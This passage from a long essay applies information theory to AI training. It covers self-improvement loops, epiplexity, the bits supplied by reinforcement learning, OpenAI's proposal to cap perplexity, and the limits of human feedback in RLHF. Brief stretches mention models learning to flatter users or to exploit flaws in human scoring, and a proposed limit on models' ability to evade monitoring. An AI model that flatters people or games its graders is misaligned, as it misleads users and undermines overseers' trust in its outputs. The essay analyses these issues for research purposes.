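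The essay also points out that old model output can contain information a new developer lacks. The older model may have learned from private or deleted documents. People also choose which outputs to publish, and picking one out of 1,024 can add up to 10 bits of information about what they wanted. A comment that identifies a mistake adds more. Laboratory measurements and tests that run a program on a real machine also add information from outside the chain.

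Self-improvement with a verifier, a procedure that checks the model's answers, doesn't require a perfect signal, though Zenil argued in January that it does and that open-ended subjects don't have one. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. About 66% of the accepted answers are right. If a new model learns from them to be right that often, another round of checking raises the share of accepted answers that are right to about 90%.

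This calculation assumes that the verifier's mistakes are random. If the verifier always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, training will make such answers more common. The verifier's quality is therefore a serious practical problem, but we can't use the data processing inequality to determine whether a particular verifier is good enough.

### Knowing the rules of chess

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better than any human at chess by playing against itself. It started with the rules and used no human games. The rules and the moves determine the result of each game, and AlphaZero had both, so the results did not give it outside information, contrary to a common explanation.

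The rules also determine whether each position is won, lost or drawn, and therefore which moves are best. With some convention for breaking ties,

H(best move | rules, position) = 0

A beginner who has just read the rules therefore has, in Shannon's sense, all the information about the best move that a world champion has. The champion plays better because they are better at working out what the rules imply. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* makes the same point about training a language model on games played by a strong chess program. The games contain nothing that the rules don't already imply, but they record the results of a great deal of computation, so the model can play well without searching.

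Mathematics is similar, because a proof follows from its axioms. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) lists several successes from systems that generate candidates and check them. AI systems had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2024. LegoNE, which searches for algorithms that find approximate equilibria in games, has since produced some with better proven guarantees than any designed by people. Results like these refute the claim that a system can't get beyond its training data by checking its own work. They are consistent with the data processing inequality, because they required no new information about the world.

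A model can sometimes improve without a checker. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority answer from 101 independent attempts is right about 98% of the time, and a developer can train the model to give that answer in a single attempt. The loop is closed because the votes depend only on the model and random numbers. The model already contained the information, but a single attempt didn't reveal it reliably.

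If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same procedure cuts its accuracy to about 2%. Closed training can therefore bring out knowledge or reinforce mistakes, and the inequality is compatible with both.

More searching can also improve predictions from the same data. In another of Zenil's experiments, programs received the first 16 digits of each sequence and had to predict the next 64. The best method searched for rules that fitted those digits and averaged their predictions, giving each rule equal weight. Its accuracy rose to 75% as the search included longer rules, compared with 54% for a small neural network trained only to predict the next digit. The search had a large advantage because its candidates included the true rule. Giving shorter rules more weight lowered accuracy to 65%, so the result is weak support for Zenil's preferred approach.

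### Information for a limited observer

Shannon's measure misses this kind of learning because it assumes unlimited computing power. Finzi and colleagues, whose work on pseudorandom generators makes the same point about randomness, proposed a measure in January 2026 that takes the observer's limits into account. They start with three claims that follow from classical theory but seem to conflict with practice:

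- Deterministic computation can't create information.
- The order of the data makes no difference to how much information they contain.
- A model trained to match a distribution can't learn more than the process that generated it contains.

To define their measure, they consider every program P that can calculate the probability of the data within a time limit T. The best program minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

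where |P| is the program's length in bits and the other term is the average surprise that remains when it predicts the data, X. The best program's length is called the epiplexity of the data, and represents the structure that the observer can learn. The remaining surprise is the time-bounded entropy, which looks random to that observer.

For example, a million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity and a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very little of either. Suppose that a 50,000-bit program reduces the surprise of another million digits to 600,000 bits, and that no other program within the time limit gives a lower total of program length and remaining surprise. Those digits have an epiplexity of 50,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 600,000 bits. A longer time limit might allow a better program, which would change both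 figures.

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much they have learned. Their quick method adds up how far the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each new token, lies above its final level. If the loss averages 3.5 bits per token over a million tokens and ends at 3, the estimate is 500,000 bits. A more rigorous method trains a student model on a teacher model's output and adds up the KL divergence between them, but it usually takes two to ten times as long. The quick estimates are typically several times larger than the rigorous ones. The two methods mostly rank datasets in a similar order, so comparisons between datasets are more reliable than the number of bits for any one dataset.

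### Cellular automata and chess games

Finzi and colleagues tested the first claim with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | What happened in training |
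|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low | The model quickly learned a simple pattern |
| 30 | High | Low | The model made no progress |
| 54 | Medium | High | The model kept improving with more computation |

All three rules are short and deterministic, so the final row has zero Shannon entropy once the first row is known. Yet the models had almost nothing to learn from two of the rules and a lot to learn from the third. A developer who wants useful synthetic data therefore has to choose carefully which computation generates it.

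The chess experiment tested whether order matters. It used games from the website Lichess, written either as the moves followed by the final position or as the final position followed by the moves. Both versions have the same total Shannon entropy. The position follows mechanically from the moves, but working out the moves from the position requires some idea of how the game could have got there. With enough computation, the second version was harder for the models to predict, but they also learned more structure from it. With little computation the gap disappeared, probably because the models learned only superficial patterns from either version.

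Their example for the third claim is Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton in which simple rules produce moving objects such as gliders. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell. A limited observer does better by learning how the objects behave, even though the objects are not part of the rules.

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will be useful. Their main theorem on how large epiplexity can get is also modest. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, it shows that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This lower bound grows far more slowly than their estimates for some natural data, so the evidence that computation can create a lot of learnable structure comes from the experiments.

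### Open and closed loops

Li and colleagues presented a different test at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. If a signal S from outside the model, such as a measurement or a person's judgement, also influences training, the inequality becomes

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S|D)

They call a loop information-open if the last term is above zero, which means that the signal carries information about X that the data, D, do not. They call any other loop information-closed and predict that it will degrade.

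In one of their own projects, they trained a model to judge whether responses followed a user's wishes, without telling it the standards, and then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. In this closed loop, the judge accepted fewer of the same responses each time, until it rejected nearly all of them.

An open loop can also go wrong. Another judge, meant to recognise correct solutions, was trained on correct examples that all came from one family of models and incorrect examples that all came from another. The first family wrote longer answers, and the judge learned to recognise length and style instead of correctness. Mixing the sources solved the problem. Under the criterion, the loop would have been open both before and after the sources were mixed, because the labels carried information about correctness.

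The criterion also fits poorly with Li and colleagues' best examples. A proof checker's verdict follows from the axioms and the proof. If D includes both, then I(X;S|D) is zero and the loop counts as closed, although they list proof checkers among the signals that open it. The verdict is new only to a learner that can't easily work it out, so explaining why proof checkers help requires a theory of observers with limited computation, such as epiplexity. The criterion works better for experiments and human feedback, which provide evidence that no amount of computation could replace.

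### Models trained on their own text

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested the simplest kind of closed loop on OLMo-2, a family of open language models. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens of text and then trained on them. These are the results when the model wrote without a prompt:

| Model | Average score before | Average score after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
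|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 59.9 | 58.6 | 11.04 | 11.84 |
| 13 billion parameters | 65.3 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.24 |

Each score is an average over six standard tests, and perplexity measures how well the model predicts its original training text. Starting the text with a few words from real documents didn't prevent the decline. In a one-round test on the smaller model, keeping only the text that the model predicted best, or only the text it predicted worst, didn't raise the average score.

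The training settings don't seem to have caused the decline. Training on a billion tokens of real text from the next stage of OLMo-2's training raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger model's unchanged at 65.3. One round of training on its own text lowered the larger model's average to 64.5. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the original training text above the smaller model's third-round text in 98% of comparisons.

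This is good evidence that training a model on its own unchecked text doesn't help, though the drop was small, at one or two points over three rounds. Nakamura and colleagues also suggest that successful self-improvement probably depends on people who design the process and so add outside intelligence, but they didn't test any of those more elaborate methods. Majority voting and self-play suggest another explanation, that the successful methods use extra computation to find better answers before training on them.

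### What the inequality rules out

A closed loop can't discover facts that are unrelated to its data. If nothing in a model's data is related to a randomly chosen four-digit code, the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it, however long it runs and however often it retrains. If the model's weights once stored the code but no longer contain any trace of it, training on the model's own output won't recover it. A model also can't work out the result of a clinical trial if the existing evidence leaves that result open, although it might design a better trial or identify something that earlier trials already imply.

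AI research depends much less on facts of this kind. A system that proposes a faster algorithm or a better training method can run it and measure the result, which opens the chain. It can also work out unnoticed consequences of mathematics and published results. How far self-improvement can go depends on the cost of computation, the quality of the tests and how much remains to be found, none of which the data processing inequality determines.

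## Capability: counting bits in training and in prediction

The data processing inequality limits what a model can learn about the world, but not how skilled it can become. Some researchers try to judge skill by counting the bits a model receives during training, and conclude that reinforcement learning, which produced today's reasoning models, is extremely inefficient. Others count the bits a model needs to encode a text. In November 2026, OpenAI suggested that AI companies use this second number to help limit how capable their systems become. Both numbers are precisely defined, but a model's ability also depends on what the bits are about.

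### One bit per attempt

Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model predicts every token in a large collection of text and is corrected on each one. During reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, and training makes whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest score is pass or fail, so a model may write thousands of tokens and get a single bit of feedback.

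In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the gap. Models choose from roughly 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and the preceding text reduces it to about 3 for most of pretraining. By comparison, the first version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per competition maths problem, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guessed a million tokens per attempt, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token.

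As a check, Ord divided GPT-4's estimated storage of 3 × 10¹³ bits by its 10¹³ training tokens and again got 3 bits per token. The match is partly luck, because the storage figure counts every binary digit of every weight. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that models retain about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. On that estimate, GPT-4 retained 0.2 bits per token, which is still 2,000 times the most that a 10,000-token attempt can supply per token.

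The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that most attempts in reinforcement learning supply less than one bit. If a model passes with probability p, the score has entropy H(p), like any yes-or-no event with that probability. This is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, but only about 0.011 bits at 0.1%, because a pass would give about 10 bits but happens once in 1,000 attempts, and an expected failure gives almost nothing. In pretraining, the text always reveals the right token, which gives −log₂ p bits, where p is now the probability the model assigned to that token.

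| Chance of being right | Bits from a pass-or-fail score | Bits from seeing the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Scores are more informative than tokens when the pass rate is above 50%, but RL may spend far less than half of its training in that range. Patel argues that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation, so a model that starts at one success in 100,000 spends most of its training at pass rates where scores provide almost no information. This would also explain why self-play works well in games, since an equally strong opponent keeps the chance of winning near one half.

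### A prediction that worked

Thinking Machines, an AI company, used the same count to predict an experimental result. In "LoRA Without Regret" (2025), John Schulman and colleagues studied low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a model's weights W alone and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are thin matrices whose shared dimension is the rank. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank-1 correction has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

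If RL supplies very few bits, a small correction to a model's weights should be able to store them all. Schulman and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. The scores contained at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, and a rank-1 correction to the whole model has about 3 million parameters. As predicted, training this correction worked as well as training all 8 billion weights. In supervised training, where every token provides information, low-rank corrections did worse than full training on large datasets.

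This is good evidence that RL's feedback fits into a small space. The theory behind it is also sound, if we state the channel carefully. Let R be the scoring rule, which the model doesn't know, and let the scores from n attempts be the channel's output. If nothing else in training depends on R, then

I(R; trained weights) ≤ H(scores) ≤ n bits

This limits what the model learns about R, but not how much the model improves. The same 320,000 bits could produce a large improvement or none.

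### Few bits about the right thing

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, at first accepted the argument that RL is inefficient, but found it hard to reconcile with how well RL works. In July 2026 he pointed out that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, and can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within hundreds or thousands. Pretraining achieves nothing comparable in ten steps. His explanation, which he calls speculative, is that pretraining supplies a huge number of bits about the wrong objective. Most of them help the model predict wording that has no bearing on whether it can do the task, whereas a pass-or-fail score measures only whether it succeeded.

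Suppose a model can approach a type of problem in 1,024 ways, tries them at random, and only one works. Identifying the right one takes 10 bits. A thousand tokens of ordinary text might carry 3,000 bits about names and phrasing but none of those 10. At a pass rate of one in 1,024, each attempt supplies about 0.011 bits, so the model needs roughly 900 attempts to gain those 10 bits. If earlier training has narrowed the choice to two approaches, one attempt is enough to identify the right one.

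Some of Millidge's evidence is weaker than it looks. He notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts usually works less well than RL, even though imitation gives the model a target at every token. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information about the task is which attempts passed. Imitation also discards the failed attempts, so a correct count of bits gives no reason to expect it to outperform RL.

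Ord and Patel had anticipated the main point. Ord wrote that these figures are upper limits, that graders could give partial credit, and that the exact wording of a hasty online comment is worth very little. Patel accepted that RL's bits may be much more valuable than pretraining's.

The argument still supports a limit on how far RL can take a model from where it starts. Millidge agrees that RL could not teach a model a language from scratch, because that requires far too many bits. RL works on language models because pretraining has already made the right behaviour reasonably likely. Where it hasn't, developers add a stage called mid-training, which gives the model examples of the kind of work that RL will then reward.

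The original argument fails as a forecast of slow progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, roughly when reasoning models and RL came into wide use. Other things also changed in those years, so RL may not explain all of the speed-up, but its low bit count clearly did not prevent it. Ord's narrower hypothesis was that RL makes models very good at the tasks they practise but does not give them the wide range of unplanned skills that pretraining did. DeepMind's early game-playing programs fit this hypothesis, since training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Researchers could test it on language models by measuring how much RL improves skills that the developers never rewarded.

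### OpenAI's proposed limit

If RL can only build on what pretraining provides, the quality of pretraining is an obvious thing to track. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how smart AI becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman as reasoning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

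The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, concludes that this amounts to having no limits. That seems too harsh, because a limit that moves only after a successful demonstration still applies until then. But because the limits can move, the choice of measure is very important.

Altman and Brockman pointed to perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for eight days earlier. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes modern AI as mostly training a compressor on a very large body of data and then harnessing the resulting intelligence. He published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models, which is their average surprise per token, also called pretraining loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*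 (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

The coding theorem links prediction to compression. A coder can use a model's predictions to store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits. If the published figures are in nats, the usual unit, a million tokens would take 1.43 million bits at a loss of 0.99 and 1.10 million at 0.76. The theorem therefore guarantees that the better model can make the file 23% smaller. No such theorem supports the link to mathematics, which is a pattern that OpenAI observed in its own models.

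### The text and the tokeniser

A model's loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Standard software licences are easy to predict, while no model can get below 3.3 bits per digit on a list of random digits. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured all 13 of its models on a fixed sample from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. Anthropic also uses its own code. Outsiders can therefore compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports.

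Perplexity also depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a model can encode a passage of 1,000 characters in 600 bits. If the tokeniser cuts the passage into 250 tokens, the model's average surprise is 2.4 bits per token and its perplexity is 5.3. If another tokeniser cuts it into 200 tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well averages 3 bits per token and has a perplexity of 8.

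O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, counts this among the practical obstacles to a shared limit. It is the easiest to remove, because companies can divide by the number of characters, which gives 0.6 bits per character in both cases. Choosing the text is harder. A public sample could end up in training data, so companies would probably need an outside body to keep a secret sample and update it as programming changes.

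### How well people predict text

A limit "relative to people" also needs a human score for comparison. Shannon found a way to measure one in 1951. He showed a reader part of a passage and had them guess the next character, one of 26 letters or a space, until they were correct. With 100 characters of context, the reader's first guess was right about 80% of the time. An identical reader could rebuild the passage from the number of guesses at each position, so those numbers contain the same information as the text. Shannon used the frequency of each number to calculate that English has between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

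Guesses show which letter someone thinks is most likely, but not how confident they are. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King measured confidence by having people bet on each letter at odds of 27 for 1. They used Kelly's theorem to convert the winnings into an entropy of about 1.3 bits per character, which corresponds to multiplying one's money by about 11 per letter. In 2019 Geng Ren, Shuntaro Takahashi and Kumiko Tanaka-Ishii repeated Shannon's guessing game online, collected 172,954 guesses, and got 1.22 bits.

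These experiments used people to measure English. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared people directly with language models. In one experiment people guessed the next token of web pages, and in another they estimated how likely each of two candidate tokens was to be the real one. People did consistently worse than even small models such as GPT-3 Ada, which was much worse than people at answering questions or writing code.

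So models passed people at predicting text years ago, when they were still poor at most useful work. Perplexity can rank models against one another, but human performance on that scale doesn't mark the point where AI becomes as capable as a person. This is a problem for OpenAI's proposal, because a company would have to choose the limit by extrapolating from what earlier models could do at each level. The record of such predictions is discouraging. *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* (2021) argued that GPT-3 had gained abilities that nobody could have foreseen from its perplexity on a standard test. After Pachocki's post, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that no one had predicted which abilities would appear where on OpenAI's scale.

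### Skills that barely change the average

A model can become much more useful without predicting text noticeably better, because most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in every 10,000 is the answer to a hard calculation, and a new model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 90%. Its loss on that token falls by ln 90, or 4.5 nats, but its average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.00045 nats. OpenAI's loss fell by about that much per week, on average, between 2022 and 2025.

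A model can also have lower perplexity than another and still be less accurate, because perplexity depends on how confident the model is. For example, two models might answer a set of questions that each have two possible answers. The first always gives the right answer a probability of 60%, so its top choice is never wrong, and its average surprise is 0.51 nats. The second gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions in ten and 40% on the tenth. It gets one question in ten wrong, but its average surprise is only 0.10 nats.

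RL widens the gap between pretraining loss and capability. Companies measure pretraining loss before RL begins, so nothing a model learns afterwards can change it. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step doesn't lower a model's perplexity either, although it can let the model solve a problem it would otherwise fail.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this the first of three objections to using loss as a limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and compared losses with scores on a capability index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the index combines many benchmarks into one score, using a statistical model of how difficult each benchmark is. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

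| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

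The table also gives some support to Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were ordinary chat models, without the long RL training that produced o1 and o3. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. This is slight evidence because it compares only two models, but it fits the view that better pretraining raises ability when later training is similar.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company can shift its loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. Companies normally want a low loss, but a company approaching a limit would want a high loss, which is easy to get. For example, it could leave code resembling the test sample out of pretraining and teach the model to program later.

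He still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on RL, which he thinks could be more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that companies could use the delay to find better training methods.

### What a limit could still do

Even so, perplexity has advantages over the alternatives. Lorica notes that it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss also reflects gains that a cap on computing power would miss, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity "a natural metric to track", according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity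 As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a first estimate of how much a limit would slow progress. He compared reasoning models with public weights and found that, at a fixed perplexity, their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code or on web pages. If it also held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could cut the pace of progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that it would carry over neatly, and a real cap would probably slow progress less, because companies would move researchers and computing power to whatever the cap didn't restrict.

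A cap would matter more now than it would have a few years ago. *Don't Worry About the Vase* points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a cap just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the gains from reasoning models. Pretraining has been improving again since early 2026. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards. At the earlier rate, loss would take nearly three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities. At the later rate, it would take less than five months. Ord suspects that the sudden acceleration may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

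Kaplan's objections therefore count against using perplexity as the only limit, but by Kaplan's own account, Pachocki wanted common limits based on loss "and other measurements". Companies would not cross these limits until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan would track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. None of these has a natural unit like the bit, and companies would have to agree on how to test for each.

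## Alignment: human feedback treated as a narrow channel

Limiting a model's capabilities would not make it do what people want. Developers train models to do so partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Each choice carries at most one bit of information. Some researchers have argued that such limits prevent AI from fully learning human values, however much feedback people give.

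The most developed version of this argument depends on a theorem about a learner that gets one piece of feedback for each new target. That theorem doesn't describe learning a fixed set of values. A related theorem, that no specification can completely capture harm, assumes its own conclusion. Feedback does have limits, but they depend on what people notice and which mistakes they share, and counting labels doesn't measure either.

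### From values to feedback

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models feedback as a chain with two stages:

U → H → Y

U is what people truly want, H is the judgement they form, and Y is the feedback they give. The AI receives Y and some public context, such as the prompt. The steps from U to H and from H to Y each have a limit on how much information they can pass on. By the data processing inequality, Y can't carry more information about U than the smaller limit, C.

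Cao then imagines M possible targets, all equally likely, each with an action that suits it and none of the others. If a right action costs nothing and a wrong one costs 1, Fano's inequality gives

error ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M

with C in bits. For about a million targets, log₂ M is 20. If the feedback carries one bit, the AI must choose wrongly at least 90% of the time.

This formula doesn't include the size of the training set. Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot get an AI below the floor, and that more complex values require more capacity. He also suggests that once the useful signal has filled the channel, further training fits the channel's quirks, which might help explain why models flatter their users or exploit flaws in how people score them.

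The lower bound on the AI's error depends heavily on how we measure error. Suppose the target is a ranking of ten items, and we measure error as the share of the 45 pairs that the AI puts in the wrong order. There are 3.6 million possible rankings, but two of them can differ on just one pair, so the lower bound from Cao's theorem is only about 2%. A random ranking gets half the pairs wrong on average.

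### One label per target

The formula doesn't include the training set because the learner in the theorem doesn't use one to find the target. Cao defines the AI's action as a function of the context and a single piece of feedback, Y. We could let Y stand for all the feedback a person ever gives, but then C would be the capacity of the whole process and would usually grow with the number of labels.

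A later step of the proof shows which reading Cao intends. Each training example has a newly drawn target, Uᵢ, and the learner gets one label, Yᵢ, about it. The learner is like a waiter with a million dishes on the menu who can ask each new customer only one yes-or-no question. Experience may teach the waiter how to interpret the answers, but not what the next customer wants.

If the target stays fixed, the learner can accumulate information across labels. Scarlett and Cevher work through this case. The learner gets at most n bits from n yes-or-no observations, so n replaces C in the formula for the floor.

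The table compares this floor with the lowest error possible with n perfectly chosen and perfectly accurate answers, again for 2²⁰ targets.

| Labels about the same target | Floor from Fano's inequality | Lowest achievable error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.999998 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.999 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

The floor disappears after 19 labels, and a learner can identify the target after 20 if the questions are well chosen. If each answer is independently wrong one time in ten, it carries at most 0.53 bits, and the floor can't disappear before the 36th label. But it still disappears, so the claim that more labels can't help is false for a fixed target with independent errors.

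Cao's model fits some real situations. For example, an assistant may serve many people who want different things, and a single click reveals little about what each person wants. Even then, people can usually say more than yes or no. A request of 100 characters carries roughly 100 bits by Shannon's estimate for English, though not all of those bits concern what the person wants.

Cao also gives an upper limit on the error, using a PAC-Bayes bound. This is a standard guarantee about how much worse a trained model can do on new cases than on its training data. Cao's version lets the information stored in the model grow by C with every label, so even with unlimited data it allows a gap of √(C/2), with C in nats. One bit allows a gap of 0.59. Anything above about 2.9 bits allows a gap of more than 1, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. With a million targets, the lower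 limit on the error at 2.9 bits is still about 0.81, so the two limits together are informative only when the AI is wrong at least four times in five.

Models can learn to flatter without a narrow channel either. If people always choose the more flattering of two answers, each label carries up to one bit about which answer flatters more, and a model that learns to flatter has correctly learned the preference in the labels. Increasing the channel's capacity would only convey that preference more clearly.

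### When more labels really can't help

A small change to Cao's model would produce a floor that more labels can't remove. Suppose people form one judgement, H, about what they want, and every label they give depends on it:

U → H → Y₁, Y₂, …, Yₙ

If H keeps only 5 of the 20 bits in U, all the labels together carry at most 5 bits about U, so the error can't fall below 70%, however large n is. This could happen if everyone who gives feedback has the same blind spot. But Cao's proof excludes this case by assuming that both stages work independently for each example.

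Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, develops a more realistic model of such blind spots, based on the economic theory of rational inattention. When people compare two answers, the log odds that they choose the first are

log odds = η + βΔ

Here Δ is how much better the first answer would seem after careful thought, β is how much attention people pay to the difference, and η is any habit that affects the choice, such as preferring longer answers. Standard reward models are built on the assumption that the log odds measure only the difference in quality.

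The target is fixed in Xing's model, and Fano's inequality adds up the information from all the labels. The number of labels needed depends on how much attention each one reflects. Suppose η is zero and people notice enough to pick the better answer 73% of the time. Identifying it with 95% reliability then requires at least four labels. With a tenth as much attention, people choose correctly 52.5% of the time and the minimum rises to about 325. With no attention, each label is a coin toss and no number of labels is enough.

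An evenly split vote is therefore ambiguous. The answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious error that nobody checked. In both cases the labels have the highest possible entropy, one bit each, but in the second they carry no information about quality. Xing also proves that votes alone can't separate quality, attention and habit, because for any assumed qualities we can choose habits that fit the votes exactly. This is a better argument than Cao's that more data may not be enough, and it doesn't depend on capacity.

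A reward model can rank answers wrongly even when most people choose the better answer in every comparison, because people notice some flaws more readily in some comparisons than in others. Suppose answer A is best, B is second and C is worst. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, perhaps because C's flaw is obvious only beside B. If each pair gets 100 votes, A wins 120 times in total and B wins 128. The standard Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a single score, therefore ranks B first. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would reduce the statistical uncertainty but leave the ranking wrong.

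Xing looked for inconsistencies of this kind in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. Patterns that no single set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of the variation in preferences, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). After allowing for sampling noise, using a single score per model lost only about 0.0013 bits per vote. The effect is probably real but small, and it doesn't have to come from limited attention because, as Xing acknowledges, combining votes from different people and prompts can produce the same patterns.

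These limits apply to votes that researchers collect passively. Researchers can learn more by giving people extra time, showing them evidence about an answer's accuracy or recording how long they take to decide. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels express stable preferences and others express none, and that researchers don't yet have tools to tell them apart.

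### Has anyone measured the capacity?

Cao doesn't measure C, but lists measuring it as a priority for future work. Psychologists' figures, such as 2.5 bits per judgement of pitch, can't replace that measurement because they apply to particular stimuli.

Cao's "capacity" also differs from Shannon's. Shannon's is the maximum over all possible input distributions, whereas Cao fixes the distribution of human wants and takes the maximum over the ways people might form and express judgements. Cao acknowledges this and compares the result to rate-distortion theory, which asks how many bits a given source needs when some error is acceptable. Oddly, though, if 99% of people want one thing and 1% want another, Cao's capacity can't exceed 0.08 bits, the entropy of their wants, even if everyone expresses their wishes perfectly.

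*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) comes closest to a measurement. It studies how many votes it takes to tell which of two models people prefer, and measures the information in a vote by the KL divergence between the actual split and an even one. A 60–40 split gives about 0.029 bits per vote, the same as Kelly's baseball tip that was right 60% of the time.

Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, the median split was about 82–18. Lee estimates that 26 votes would usually be enough to detect a preference that strong. A tenth of the pairs had splits of 58–42 or closer, which would take about 395 votes or more to detect. On MT-Bench, which uses a curated set of prompts, a tenth of pairs had splits closer than 55–45 and needed at least 1,175 votes.

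These figures depend on how different the models are, so they don't measure a human capacity. The same people would supply more information per vote if one model were much worse. The figures also describe which model people choose, which may differ from what they would want after careful thought. But Lee's theorems show that information accumulates from vote to vote, and that an inconclusive result often means researchers collected too few votes.

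### Can a rule capture harm?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a broader claim, that neither rules nor learned preferences nor more data can ever specify harm completely. If O is whether a situation is really harmful and R is what the specification records about it, Young's central theorem is

I(O;R) < H(O)

for any system where harm is "external" to the specification.

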